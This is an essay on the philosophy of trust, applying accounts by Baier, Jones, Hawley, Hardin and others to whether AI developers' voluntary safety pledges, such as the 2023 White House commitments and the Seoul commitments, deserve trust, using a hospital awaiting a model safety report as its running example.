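# Trust in AI Developers' Safety Commitments: Three-Place Accounts Tested Against the Record

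## What does it mean to trust a developer in one domain and for one reason?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have publicly promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, publish the test results and, in extreme cases, withhold a model from release. These promises are mostly voluntary and carry no penalty of their own, so people and institutions that plan around them have to judge the developers who made them.

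In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier complained of a "strange silence" about trust in moral philosophy. Most writers on trust since then have treated it as a three-place relation, in which one party trusts another in some matter. On this account, "Is OpenAI trustworthy?" has no answer until the person asking specifies who is trusting OpenAI and in what matter. Karen Jones, in a 2012 article she drafted under the title *From Trust to Trustworthiness*, added that a trustworthy party must do the job and also give weight to the fact that somebody is counting on it.

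A simple example of how these ideas work is a developer's pledge to publish a safety report whenever it releases a new model. Seven companies made a similar promise to the US government in July 2023. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they commit to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", covering their safety tests, the model's significant limitations and its effects on society. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), point out that this was the only one of the document's eight commitments that required the companies to make information public. Outsiders can therefore at least check whether a company published its report.

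In this example, a hospital wants to let its staff ask the developer's next model medical questions. It has nobody who can test models, so it has set aside the two weeks after the release to read the developer's report and decide.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

The hospital relies on the developer, and reliance does not take much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* summarises Richard Holton's view that to rely on something happening is to plan around the supposition that it will, which a person can do while having doubts. People rely on chairs, on the weather and on other people's greed. For Baier, trust is reliance that also leaves a person open to betrayal. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Had he slept in one morning, Baier observes, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, much less betrayed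 them.

The same missing report can be a failed forecast for one party and a broken commitment to another. A stock analyst has noticed that the developer always posts a report within a day of a release, and she supposes it does so because the test scores make good advertising. If the next model comes without a report, her forecast was wrong. The hospital understood the pledge as a commitment to the people who would use the model, including itself, so if no report comes, it has grounds for complaint. A commitment differs from a statement of intent in the same way, because a commitment entitles others to have it kept.

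For Baier, trusting people differs from relying on them because it means depending on their goodwill toward us, and not merely on their habits or fears. Other philosophers accept the distinction but explain it differently. Katherine Hawley, for example, explains it by the presence of a commitment, whatever the motive. Baier did not think that trust usually occurs without reliance on other motives. In her example, a shopkeeper in a town where someone has been poisoning food takes precautions to protect his profits. His customers can rely on that motive and also trust him to want them unharmed. A hospital can likewise rely on a developer's fear of bad press and also trust the developer.

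In her Tanner Lectures, *Trust*, Baier (1991) describes a husband whose bank has a standing order to send his wife flowers every birthday. His wife could say that she trusts him to remember the date, but only ironically or sourly. The same would be true of saying that we trust a developer to report on its models if its release software posted a filled-in template with each one. The case illustrates that trust involves giving someone discretion. The truster lets the trusted party decide, within limits, how best to look after what is in its care, and waits a while before asking for an account. The White House commitments leave developers this kind of discretion. Developers are to report their tests for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and they decide what that extent is. The hospital can see that a report exists, but not what the developer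 left out or why.

Trust is the hospital's attitude, trustworthiness is a property of the developer, and either can exist without the other. Philosophers call trust "warranted" in more than one sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes trust based on good evidence from trust in a party that happens to be trustworthy. In the sense useful for safety pledges, trust is warranted when the truster has good evidence that the trusted party is trustworthy in the relevant domain.

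Suppose the hospital's director trusts the developer because its chief executive came across well in an interview. If the developer is trustworthy about its reports, Jones would call her trust fitting, as fear is fitting toward what is dangerous. Her trust is still unwarranted, because the interview gave her little evidence about the reports. Her deputy trusts the developer because he has read its reports on the last six models and compared them with outside tests. His trust is warranted, but it is mistaken if the developer has quietly decided to stop publishing.

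Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager who may well misuse it, hoping that being treated as responsible will make him responsible. Jones leaves open whether such hopes can justify trust, while Russell Hardin, whose account of trust rests on self-interest, holds that only evidence can. A government that accepts voluntary pledges from a young industry might reasonably be acting on a similar hope, but a hospital can't do the same because it has patients to protect.

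### The three places

People use the verb "trust" with one, two or three terms. *A trusts* describes a temperament, a general readiness to rely on others. *A trusts B* specifies who is trusted but not with what, and *A trusts B with X* specifies both. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of trusting a neighbour to water your plants but not to look after your daughter. Only the three-place form can express both parts of that attitude.

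Most philosophers of trust regard the three-place form as basic. Paul Faulkner objects that an infant trusts its mother without having any task in mind. Domenicucci and Holton compare trust with love, since hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra as loving her for something. Defenders reply that the two-place form, simply trusting someone, can be derived from the three-place one. Hawley, for instance, treats trusting someone as relying on them to meet whatever commitments they have.

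The dispute seems less pressing for developers than for families, because nobody's relationship to OpenAI is like an infant's to its mother, and developers' pledges are already divided by subject. Hawley's reply also implies that a remark like "I trust Anthropic" would have to cover every commitment the company has, and few people who say such things have looked at more than one or two.

Some social scientists call a party trustworthy when it is likely enough to do the useful thing, for whatever reason. Jones objects that this also makes trustworthiness a two-place relation, between a party and an act, and leaves out the truster. The claim that a developer will probably publish can be true even if no hospital is waiting, and the hospital can't learn from it how the developer would treat the hospital's dependence.

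The pledge names an act, but the third place in Jones's definition is a *domain*, a range of matters in which one party counts on another. She prefers domains because she thinks even modest trustworthiness must reach beyond one specific action. For example, the developer could publish a two-page report on release day that omits every test it ran, leaving the hospital without the help it was counting on to make a decision.

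Baier's lectures draw a related distinction between promises or contracts, which assure someone of a particular act, and ordinary invitations to trust, which assure someone that their welfare will be well looked after. Safety pledges name particular acts, as promises do, but developers also offer them as a reason to feel safe. A developer can therefore perform the acts it pledged and still fail to look after the welfare of the people it reassured.

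### Jones's definition, clause by clause

Jones calls the core notion *basic trustworthiness*. In a light paraphrase, B is trustworthy to A in domain D if and only if

- B is competent in D, and
- if A were to count on B in D, B would take that fact as a compelling reason to do what A was counting on it to do.

Goodwill does not make up for a lack of competence. Baier retells a John Updike story in which a father in a swimming pool urges his three-year-old son to jump, then misses the catch. He meant no harm, but the boy still went under. A developer that publishes all its reports on time, but bases them on tests too weak to show what the model can do, is in the same position. For Jones, competence also includes understanding what the other party wants. People can fail at this by doing too little, as when someone doesn't realize they were expected to catch something, or by doing too much,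 like Baier's babysitter who decides to improve the nursery by painting it purple. A developer fails at it if the hospital wants error rates on medical questions and gets forty pages on rude language, even if the developer worked diligently on the report.

In Jones's sense, A counts on B when A's plans include an expectation of B that will leave A worse off if it proves false. A blogger who would lose nothing if the report never appeared merely expects it, while the hospital, with two weeks and no testers, counts on it. Jones adds that some dependence is inescapable, and that people may have to count on an outcome they gravely doubt. Much of the public's dependence on developers is inescapable in this way. Even a person who has never used a chatbot has a stake in whether someone tested the newest model for its usefulness to a bioterrorist.

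The developer must be able to respond to the fact that someone is counting on it, but its staff need not think of it in those words. Jones treats "A is counting on me" as shorthand for many ordinary thoughts, such as not wanting to let people down, or even "it's what I always do". Someone who acts from habit can still be trustworthy, provided they would think of the people depending on them if something threatened to break the habit. Jones suggests that Kant was probably an obliging man who would have cared had he known that his neighbours set their day by him. If so, he was trustworthy to them about the time, although his morning routine did not express that trustworthiness while he was unaware of them. A safety report that goes out because it is on the release checklist may be like Kant's routine. Jones allows for various motives behind the response, such as conscientiousness, friendship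 or professional pride, but she excludes fear and self-interest, which her rivals dispute.

The clause "were A to do so" means that the definition describes a disposition. A developer can be trustworthy to a hospital that has never heard of it, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. But a developer that has published ten reports, all of them flattering and easy to produce, has not yet faced a situation that would show whether it has the disposition.

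Jones distinguishes a compelling reason, which other considerations do not easily outweigh, from an overriding one. A trustworthy party either does what it was trusted to do or has one of two kinds of excuse. Something may have stopped a competent party from succeeding, such as a data loss that wipes out the test results just before the release. Or abnormal circumstances may have produced a weightier reason. For example, if the tests show that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer has grounds for not publishing the details.

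A rival's product launch is a weaker excuse, because rivals launch models all the time and a pressure that turns up at every release is not an abnormal circumstance. If the developer gives in to it every time, then the hospital's dependence was never compelling to the developer, however sincerely the developer's staff regretted the outcome. Jones accepts that cases in between will be contentious. "Compelling" is vague, people will disagree about whether a party gave a reason that much weight, and the untrustworthy can claim that something else was more urgent. She regards this as a true feature of judging trustworthiness, not a defect in the account. That seems right, but it makes the definition harder to use as a test, because we can conclude little from one missing report until the developer has explained it.

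Trust still has only three places, for the truster, the developer and the domain, and each can be filled differently from case to case. The compelling reason is not a fourth place because it stays the same in every case, as does the demand for competence. Similarly, "sibling" has only two places, one for each person, and sharing a parent is part of what the word means.

Under this definition, the developer is trustworthy to the hospital in the domain of public safety reporting if it meets two conditions. It can test its models and describe the results well enough for the hospital to use them. It would also treat the hospital's dependence on a report as a reason to publish it, and a tight launch date or an embarrassing result would not easily outweigh that reason.

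Whether a developer deserves trust can depend on the domain. Guarding a model against theft takes different people with different skills than reporting does, so a record of punctual reports is very little evidence of how well a developer guards its models. Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence, and the companies averaged 53% across all the White House commitments but 17% on securing the models. These scores at least fit the idea that a developer can be more trustworthy in one domain than in another.

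Being trustworthy to one party can require a developer to be untrustworthy to another. If a security agency is counting on the developer to keep a hazardous test result quiet, and an outside biologist is counting on it to publish the same result so that she can check it, the developer must let one of them down. Jones gives the example of a spy who has infiltrated a genocidal enemy on behalf of a liberation army. To be trustworthy to the army, the spy must be untrustworthy to the enemy. Jones concludes that trustworthiness is not a virtue, because trustworthiness to one party can require letting another down, whereas honesty never requires a lie. Investors, customers, governments and the wider public all count on developers at once, often in the same domain, so a complaint that a developer is untrustworthy is incomplete unless it names the party that the developer let down.

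### Rich trustworthiness

A developer could fully satisfy the definition and still be of no use to the hospital if the hospital could not tell that it did. Jones therefore adds a second notion, *rich trustworthiness*. In *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, Alfano and Huijts, who apply her work to technology companies, quote the published definition. B is richly trustworthy to A if there are at least some domains in which B is competent and would respond to A's dependence, and B is willing and able to signal those domains reliably to A.

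They give a practical reason why she needs the addition. When nobody can tell who is trustworthy, people who would benefit from relying on the trustworthy must guess whom to rely on or go without their help, and the trustworthy miss out on the credit and resources that trust would have brought them.

Unlike the basic definition, this one has no single domain to fill in. It relates B to A across all domains, and B's rating depends on whether its signals match the facts. The second part of the definition is easy to meet, since one domain is enough. A developer that admits it could not keep a hostile state from stealing its models, and reliably publishes good safety reports, could be richly trustworthy to the hospital. A competitor with better security and equally good reports might not be, if it claims more than it can deliver.

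Jones wants the signal to come mainly from conduct. She quotes Baier's remark that most people cannot accept "Trust me!" at will, because either they already trust the speaker or they want to know why they should. By this standard, a pledge is a weak signal on its own because it is only words. It gains strength from conduct that outsiders can observe before they have to depend on the pledge, such as full and unflattering reports on earlier, less important models. Sending a true signal also takes self-knowledge, since a developer that overrates its own testing will mislead people even in good faith.

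Jones also argues that people are always signalling what others can expect of them, whether or not they mean to, through a background of social understandings. Part of rich trustworthiness is knowing when to lower those expectations. A developer that intends to report only on its flagship models would have to say so before users of its small, cheap models began to plan around reports.

This is hard to apply to companies, because "to A" suggests a partner whom B knows, and a developer doesn't know most of the people who rely on it. Alfano and Huijts therefore define a *global* version of trustworthiness, which comes in degrees that depend on how many others B is trustworthy toward, in which fields, and how compelling B finds their dependence. They suggest two ways for a large organisation to signal trustworthiness to people it doesn't know. It can explain its reasoning as well as its decisions,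 so that outsiders see which considerations influence it, and it can get parties whom the public already trusts to vouch for it. In the reporting case, the developer might publish its argument that a model was safe enough to release, including the considerations against release, which would give the hospital much more useful information than a table of scores alone.

### What developers have pledged

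The public promises fall into three main groups. The earliest to involve a government are the White House commitments, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made in July 2023. Eight more companies, Nvidia, IBM and Cohere among them, joined in September, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced, and Apple followed in July 2024. The document sorts its eight commitments under three headings:

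- *Safety:* attack one's own models to find their faults (red-teaming), with the help of outside experts, and share information about risks with other companies and governments.
- *Security:* protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and the thing a thief would want, and reward outsiders who report flaws.
- *Trust:* help people to recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish the reports already described, do research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

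These commitments differ a good deal in how far anyone could rely on them. A hospital can plan around a report, but it is hard to see how anyone could plan around the sentence in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", since almost any conduct would be consistent with it. Wang and colleagues had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone, because the originals included no test for whether they had been fulfilled. The reporting commitment became seven indicators, covering capabilities, limitations, appropriate uses, inappropriate uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing.

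The commitments also cover fewer models than a plain pledge to report on every model would. In the July text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. For the September signatories, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model of the company making the commitment. If the hospital meant to use an inexpensive, mid-sized model from a July signatory, it may have been counting on a report that nobody had promised. The July wording also leaves unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day of each release. If it means the day of release, a developer whose new model did not surpass the industry frontier would owe no report on it. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground,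 and the later rescission of the Biden administration's executive order on AI did not undo them.

The second group dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the large American developers. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company undertook to publish a policy on how it would measure the risks of its most advanced models, which risks it would regard as intolerable, and how it would keep risks below that threshold. If it could not do so, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system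 at all".

That last promise, to hold back a catastrophic model, matters much more than a promise to publish reports, and people depend on it in a different way. The hospital chose to rely on a report and could have hired testers instead. Hardly anyone can plan around the chance that a developer will fail to hold back such a model, so this is Jones's inescapable kind of dependence. As for signalling, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, expected the Seoul commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but added that regulation would have to accompany them.

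The third group consists of the policies that the Seoul signatories promised, although some predate the summit. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on testing its models for dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year. Typically, the developer promises that if tests show a model can do a certain dangerous thing, it will have certain protections in place before going further. Earlier versions of the RSP contained a pause pledge, a promise to stop scaling up or deploying models if safeguards fell behind capabilities. Frameworks are far more detailed than the White House document, so they give people much more to count on. But each developer writes its own, largely judges for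 itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can revise the text when it sees fit.

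## Must a trustworthy party be moved by the fact that others count on it?

Suppose the developer publishes a complete, readable safety report on release day. It might do so out of concern for the hospital, respect for its own promise or fear of a regulator, and the hospital would get the same report in each case. Philosophers of trust agree that a trusted party must be competent and willing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the standard conditions for trust, but they disagree about which motive, if any, the willingness must come from.

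Jones thinks a trustworthy developer must give weight to the fact that somebody is counting on it. Some of her rivals require a warmer motive than that, and others think a party's motives don't matter as long as it does what it committed to do. They all write mainly about people, so applying their views to a developer means assuming, for now, that a company can have motives.

### Goodwill and the con artist

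In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier describes trust, to a first approximation, as accepting vulnerability to another party's ill will or lack of goodwill without expecting either. A trustworthy party would then be one whose goodwill toward the truster lasts.

Baier's best argument for goodwill is that an agreement covers only the contingencies the parties imagined. When her drains are clogged, she lets the municipal plumber into her basement. She could not list the methods he may use unless she were a competent plumber herself, and it would not occur to her to make him promise not to blow her up. For everything the agreement leaves out, she depends on his skill and on his wishing her no harm. The hospital is in much the same position, because it would need its own testers to specify which tests a medical model ought to pass.

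Fear can't replace goodwill as a basis for trust. Baier imagines a traditional father who leaves the care of his children to his wife. He can sensibly keep trusting her even if he suspects she has aims of her own, provided he thinks those aims won't prevail. If he concludes that only fear of punishment keeps her caring for them, he no longer trusts her and is only relying on his power to threaten. He would then be wise to leave her almost no discretion, since she could use it against him. By the same reasoning, a hospital that thought the developer reported only out of fear should want someone else to specify the tests, and should not want the developer to keep deciding what it is "responsible" to disclose.

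Baier also proposes a test for whether a trust relationship is morally decent. Each side asks whether what it relies on in the other would survive if the other learned of that reliance. If the hospital tells the developer's staff that it relies on their professional pride, their pride will probably grow. But if the developer relies on the hospital not noticing which tests are missing, telling the hospital so would probably prompt it to look for them. Baier allows exceptions. People who trust their fellow citizens not to commit crimes rely partly on fear of the police, and hardly anyone takes offence.

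The standard counterexample to goodwill accounts is the con artist, who exploits his victim's goodwill without trusting her. A man telephones a retired teacher, says he has lost his wallet abroad and asks for money. He seems to fit Baier's description of a person who trusts, because he relies on the teacher's goodwill toward him and is exposed to its limits. The paper *Demoralising Trust* notes that he also fits some accounts that define trust by how the other party responds to being depended on, because he expects that response. Baier could answer that the man fails her moral test, since his scheme depends on a gullibility that would vanish if the teacher knew about it. But this shows only that his reliance is indecent and doesn't answer the objection that it is not trust.

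The example is a weaker objection to an account of trustworthiness. The teacher is the sort of person one would want to rely on, but she can't tell real dependence from pretended dependence. A developer can have the same problem. Somebody posing as a hospital might ask for unpublished test results on dangerous pathogens and say that patients' lives depend on them. Jones's definition allows the developer to refuse, because a compelling reason can still be outweighed. But it also implies that a trustworthy developer needs some skill at judging who is really counting on it.

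Goodwill may also be unnecessary. A patient trusts a doctor to deliver bad news, which a kind doctor might shrink from doing. *Demoralising Trust* traces how philosophers broadened the idea of goodwill to cover such cases. In her early work, Jones allowed goodwill to rest on honesty, integrity or decency, and where little is at stake she required only an absence of malice. Carolyn McLeod replaced goodwill with moral integrity, and added that the two parties' moral views must be similar enough for the truster to count on the other party in the matter at hand. On her account, a biologist who thinks openness is a moral duty could not trust a developer to publish hazardous findings if the developer believes it is morally obliged to keep them secret. She could still trust it to guard its models against theft, provided they agree about that. By 2012 Jones had abandoned the goodwill requirement.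 Banu, in *Whom Do We Trust?*, reports her later view that goodwill is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthiness.

### Who is entitled to feel betrayed?

Richard Holton dealt with the con artist by looking at the truster's reactions. In *Deciding to Trust, Coming to Believe* (1994), he borrowed P. F. Strawson's idea of a participant stance, the attitude people take toward those they hold responsible for how they treat others, as opposed to things they merely manage. For Holton, to trust someone to do something is to rely on them to do it while taking that stance toward them. The truster is ready to feel betrayed if they fail and grateful if they succeed.

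This seems to handle the case of the man on the telephone. If the teacher hangs up, he loses money he hoped for, but she has not betrayed him. Holton's account also allows people to trust others before they have made up their minds about whether those others will come through. In a drama class exercise, a blindfolded student who lets herself fall can decide to trust her classmates to catch her, even if she has no settled belief that they will.

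*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a puzzle for both Holton and Baier. People rely on others for practical reasons, but trust does not respond to practical reasons in the same way, so it is unclear how trust could be a kind of reliance. The hospital, for example, has an excellent reason to rely on the developer's report because it has no testers, but its lack of testers gives it no reason to think well of the developer.

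A vain enough con artist might also feel betrayed, and Holton needs to be able to say that the man has no right to. *Demoralising Trust* collects several proposals about where a right to feel betrayed comes from. Zac Cogley derives it from the relationship between the two parties. Philip Nickel thinks the truster must believe that the other party has a moral obligation to act. Marc Cohen and John Dienhart suggest that the act of entrusting is enough by itself. That would suit the hospital but alarm the developer, since any stranger could then acquire a claim on the developer by deciding to trust it.

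Holton's definition describes trusters, so it leaves largely open what would make a developer deserve their trust. Banu reads him as holding that trustworthy people take another's trust as reason enough to respond well to it, whatever else motivates them. On that reading, Holton's view is fairly close to Jones's.

### Keeping a promise without caring about the promisee

Katherine Hawley thinks the right to feel betrayed comes from a commitment. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), she describes a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, and who lets her eat the leftovers. If he brings less one day, she goes hungry but has no grounds for complaint. In a second version, they enjoy eating together, he tells her what he plans to bring tomorrow, and she says how much she is looking forward to it. If he then turns up with nothing, she could reasonably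 expect an apology. She relied on him in both versions, but he did something to commit himself only in the second.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the definitions she drew from such cases. To trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not to rely on them to meet it.

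A strength of this account is that it explains why distrust is more than an absence of trust. *The Attitude of Trust is Basic* (Faulkner 2015) recounts Hawley's example of colleagues who may be planning to buy her champagne to celebrate an honour. They would not want her to trust them to do it, because her trust would turn a treat into something they owed her. But if she brought her own bottle, she would not be distrusting them. Similarly, a hospital that ignores a developer's free newsletter does not thereby distrust the developer.

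In *How to Be Trustworthy* (2019), Hawley extended the idea to trustworthiness. Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, describes the result as a negative disposition, namely to avoid unfulfilled commitments. A party can do this by keeping the commitments it makes and by declining any it may be unable to meet. Suppose a government asks five developers to promise that no foreign state will ever steal their models. Four sign, and the fifth says it can't guarantee this. The four will look better to the public, but if they can't guarantee it either, the fifth has behaved more as Hawley thinks a trustworthy party should.

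A developer could take this too far and refuse to promise anything, leaving itself few commitments to break. Hawley's defenders can reply that people also take on commitments without formal promises, as the colleague with the lunch did, so any developer that deals with the public will have some. They can add that a party can be trustworthy without being much help. That seems fair, and it shows why Jones was right to want a separate notion of rich trustworthiness, which requires a party to be useful to others in some way and to let them know how.

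The more common objection concerns the person who keeps a promise without caring about the promisee. Banu describes someone who hates another person but does what that person trusts him to do because it is right. On Hawley's account, his hatred does not stop him from being trustworthy. Many people feel that trustworthiness must involve more than this kind of reliability, and Hawley acknowledges the complaint in her book.

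Baier sharpens the complaint with two cases. Shakespeare's Shylock keeps to the letter of his agreement, but she thinks he is untrustworthy because he ignores the unwritten conditions that everyone understands. The second case is a friend who has promised to help her move house. He arrives and announces that he has left his mother, who has suddenly fallen ill, to look after herself because he couldn't break his promise. Baier would accept no further promises from him.

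Hawley could reply that neither man understood his commitment. A promise to help with a move doesn't cover the day one's mother falls ill, and the friend should have known that. Likewise, a developer that posts two empty pages on release day hasn't kept its pledge to report, because reporting means informing people. This is a good reply, but if a commitment includes whatever a sensible and well-disposed person would read into it, a party needs sense and some goodwill to know what it has committed to, which brings back some of what Hawley wanted to leave out.

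Jones and Hawley disagree most clearly about commitments that nobody is counting on. If every hospital has hired its own testers and nobody reads the developer's reports any more, the developer can quietly stop publishing them without letting anybody down in Jones's sense. It still falls short by Hawley's standard, because it has not fulfilled its commitment. Hawley's standard seems better here, because a developer that judges for itself when readers have stopped depending on a report will sometimes be wrong, and a promise is supposed to spare readers that risk.

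*Demoralising Trust* tries to combine Hawley's focus on commitments with the motives her account leaves out. In the paper's view, a truster expects a commitment to move the other party to act. The commitment can be to an action, a goal, a project or another person. It need not be moral, since colleagues often trust each other to do a good job without judging each other's characters. The paper deals with trust between individuals, chiefly intimates, and sets institutions aside. If the idea carries over to companies, a developer whose engineers are devoted to good testing could be trustworthy about testing even if they never think about the hospitals that count on it.

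Clark (2024), a thesis on what makes a business trustworthy, connects commitment with reliance more directly. On Clark's view, people's dealings with businesses consist mostly of relying on them, and being trustworthy in the relevant sense means responding to an obligation. A party acquires that obligation by offering its own reliability to others as a reason. This account fits safety pledges well, because a developer that publishes a pledge tells people that they may plan around it, and so owes them something. The developer needs to respond to that obligation, but it need not feel any affection for those people.

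### Can self-interest be enough?

Russell Hardin, a political scientist, thought philosophers asked for too much. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he argued that one person trusts another when she thinks it is in the other's interest to take her interests seriously in the matter at hand, usually because the other wants their relationship to continue. He called this *encapsulated interest* because the trusted party's interests include the truster's, rather than merely happening to coincide with them. A developer that wants the hospital to renew its contract next year has a reason to find out what the hospital needs from a report, including things the pledge doesn't mention.

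Hardin's view fits the way social scientists came to the subject. As Banu explains, they wanted to know how trust could arise among self-interested people, and an answer that required goodwill would have assumed away the problem. Hardin's view is also attractive for judging companies, because a hospital can find out who pays a developer and how badly a scandal would hurt the company far more easily than it can find out what the company's executives care about.

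Jones's objection, in Banu's summary, is that interests are not a stable motive. If the developer decides to leave the medical market, its interests no longer include the hospital's. Simpson (2023), in *The Value of Trust*, makes a similar point about threats and manipulation. A person who complies because of a threat loses her reason to comply once she works out how to escape it, whereas someone who treats being trusted as a reason to be trustworthy will stay reliable through many more changes of circumstance. Simpson admits that this is only a tendency. Authoritarian regimes can rely on force for a long time, and trust is unstable where betrayal is tempting and has few consequences. Hardin could add that goodwill is also unstable, and that a company's need for repeat customers may outlast several well-meaning chief executives.

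Simpson also imagines an egoist, who cares about other people only so far as their welfare affects hers. She can see that trusting others often gets her better results than deceiving or threatening them. He argues that if she could accept everything an account says about why trust is valuable, the account must be missing something, because she lives among other people without really living with them. This objection is serious for an account of friendship, but it has less force against an account of trust in software suppliers, because few customers want a personal relationship with their supplier.

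Differences of power are harder for Hardin to handle. According to Banu, Baier thinks that theories like his leave out many cases in which one side has far more power and considerable discretion. For example, a person who has never bought anything from the developer could be among the victims if a badly tested model helped somebody make a pathogen. The developer has no relationship with her that it wants to continue. It might protect her anyway to preserve its general reputation, but then her interests matter to it only as far as other people notice what happens to her. On Hardin's account, a developer can easily be trustworthy to its customers without being trustworthy to the public.

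### Reliance that gives its own reason

Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, in *The Empowering Theory of Trust* (2017), agree with Jones that reliance can itself move the trusted party, but they focus on *manifest* reliance, which the truster shows and both sides know about. By openly relying on someone, a truster shows that she thinks the person can do what she is relying on them to do. This can give the person a reason to do it and help them live up to her view of them.

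Their theory explains how trust can help to produce trustworthiness, which the others treat as an oddity. The parents who lend their car to an unreliable teenager may be making the teenager more reliable rather than ignoring the evidence. In an earlier paper, *The Cunning of Trust* (1995), Pettit had argued that trust can have this effect largely because people want others to think well of them, even if they have few other virtues. *Demoralising Trust* lists that paper among the accounts that treat trust as a calculated gamble on what others will do.

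Suppose the hospital has never told anyone that it waits for the developer's reports. On Jones's definition, the developer may already be trustworthy to the hospital, because it would respond if it knew the hospital was waiting. McGeer and Pettit's theory suggests that the hospital should tell the developer this in a letter, since the letter could add to the developer's reasons to respond.

The obvious counterexample is a party that doesn't care. A traveller who asks a pickpocket to watch her suitcase makes her reliance fully manifest, but this only makes the theft easier. McGeer and Pettit can reply that manifest reliance gives people a reason without guaranteeing that they act on it, and that it works on those who have some capacity to respond. For developers, though, the desire for good opinion has a particular weakness, because it leads them to favour whoever is visible. A letter from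 a national association of hospitals will get more attention than one clinic's unspoken plans. A company that wants readers to think well of it also has a reason to make its report *look* thorough, which costs less than running more tests.

### If trusting a party comes first

All these accounts concern trust in someone about a particular matter, or to do a particular thing. Jacopo Domenicucci and Holton, in *Trust as a Two-Place Relation* (2017), argue that simply trusting someone is more basic, as loving someone is. Holton had changed his emphasis since 1994. Faulkner goes further and treats even the one-place attitude of being a trusting person as basic. He gives the example of an infant who trusts its mother without having a task in mind, and he adds four arguments that bear more on safety pledges than this example does.

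Faulkner begins with ordinary language. If a woman trusts her brother, there must be something she trusts him to do, but it needn't be any particular thing. Trusting a man to fix a car, however, doesn't imply trusting him more generally. Faulkner infers that trusting someone in general is more fundamental than trusting them to do a specific thing.

Faulkner next argues from distrust. Nobody says that they "distrust a mechanic to deliver the mail". They don't rely on him for mail because that isn't his job, and this doesn't affect their attitude to him. So Faulkner thinks that if trust and distrust are opposites, both must be attitudes to a person. He also argues that losing trust leads to distrust rather than to a neutral state. Someone who trusts her mechanic takes the honesty of his quote for granted, and if she stops doing so, she now distrusts him.

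For the same reason, Faulkner argues, some promises are self-defeating. He cites Bernard Williams's remark that a stranger who says "I promise not to murder you" is unlikely to reassure anyone. Decent people take it for granted that they won't murder each other, and a promise only draws attention to the possibility that they might. The developers' promise in Seoul to hold back a catastrophic model is uncomfortably similar.

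Faulkner's remaining argument is about trustworthiness itself. A man set on a harmful plan asks his friend for her car keys, and she refuses. He feels let down, but refusing was the trustworthy thing to do. Faulkner concludes that trustworthiness can't mean doing what one is trusted to do. Similarly, a developer might hold back a new model because safety tests went badly, even though a customer has planned its year around the release. On Jones's definition, the developer let the customer down but is excused because it had a weightier reason, while on Faulkner's view it did nothing that needs excusing.

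*Trust within Limits* replies to Faulkner and to Domenicucci and Holton that the basic notion is trusting someone *in a domain*. This considerably weakens the arguments about distrust and the car keys. People can't distrust a company "to publish a report", but they can distrust it about security while trusting it about testing. If the friend's domain is looking after the man's welfare, rather than handing over whatever he asks for, then she met his trust by keeping her keys. Faulkner also supposes that trusting someone to do a thing combines an attitude with an act of reliance. This is doubtful, because the hospital can trust the developer to report honestly on a model that the hospital never uses.

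If the two-place view is right, kept pledges would do less to build general trust, because trusting a developer to publish reports would not imply trusting the developer. A breach in one domain would do more harm, because people who lost their general trust would come to distrust the developer even in domains where it had done nothing wrong. A detailed list of pledges might also be more a symptom of missing trust than a way of creating it.

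That last point seems weaker for companies than for friends and spouses. Baier regards contracts as a device that lets mutually suspicious strangers cooperate without much risk to either. The public and the developers are strangers, so neither insults the other by asking it to spell out even an obvious promise. The claim that distrust spreads is more plausible. A person who learns that a developer hid a test result may well stop believing what it says about theft, and with some reason, because the same executives may be responsible for both.

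### One report, kept for four reasons

A developer can deliver a report on time for reasons that have nothing to do with its trustworthiness. In Carter's example, a borrower tries to cheat a lender but repays the money by accident, so the lender's reliance succeeds but his trust does not. Carter adds that even a trustworthy borrower might repay on one occasion only because somebody threatened him, in which case the repayment would not be an exercise of his trustworthiness.

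The accounts are easier to compare if we assume that, in each variant, the developer's reason for keeping the reporting pledge is settled, so that it would act on the same reason at the next release. In every variant, the developer is competent and publishes the same report on the same day.

- *Readers count on it.* The staff know that hospitals and others plan around the report, and they publish it for that reason.
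- *It promised.* The company keeps its word and gives no thought to who reads the report.
- *Fear of a fine.* A law penalises missing reports, and without the penalty the company would not publish.
- *Coincidence.* Nobody remembers the pledge, but a research team has written up the same tests for a conference whose deadline falls in release week.

The coincidence can't be a settled reason in the same sense, since the next conference may fall in another month.

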